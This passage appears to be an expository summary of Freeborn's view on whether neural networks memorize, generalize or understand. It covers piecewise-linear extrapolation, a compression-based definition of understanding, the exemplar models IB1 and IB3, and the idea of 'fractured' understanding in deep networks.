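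Networks can also extrapolate beyond the range of stored responses, which an average of those responses cannot do. Freeborn describes a common kind of network that divides its input space into regions and computes a separate linear function in each. The outermost regions extend indefinitely, so the network's output follows a straight line far enough from the training data, as EXAM's does. That line can still be badly wrong, as it is for the third group's curve.

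### Freeborn's account of understanding

Freeborn argues that disputes over whether networks memorize or generalize are often really about whether they understand anything. On this account, a system understands some property of a target, such as the motion of an object, if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, corresponds stably to the target and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. Understanding comes in degrees, and a system that only memorizes its training data has none.

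In one demonstration, Freeborn trained a network with 697 adjustable numbers on 262,144 points from a formula describing a curved surface. The network approximated the surface by joining many flat pieces. It had about 376 training points for each adjustable number, so it could hardly have stored the points one by one.

Exemplar models are hard cases for this account. The nearest-neighbor program IB1 keeps every training item, so it doesn't compress its training data, yet it can predict new items well. IB3 discarded most of the heart-patient cases and diagnosed new patients more accurately than IB1 did, so it comes closer to understanding in Freeborn's sense, even though it kept only individual cases. One could also argue that IB1 compresses the target if not the training data, because a limited set of cases and a similarity function provide answers for any number of new patients. Whether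 IB1 understands anything then depends on whether the description has to compress the training data or the target.

Freeborn concludes that deep networks often understand things, but in a fractured way. They tend to use many pieces of knowledge, each reliable in a limited area, instead of a few general principles. Their internal features also often don't match the natural variables of the target. This could explain why a network succeeds at hard tasks and fails at apparently easier ones.

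Freeborn does not extend this conclusion to language models in general, because they raise two questions that need different evidence. One is whether a model understands language, and the other is whether understanding language gives it any understanding of the world that language describes.
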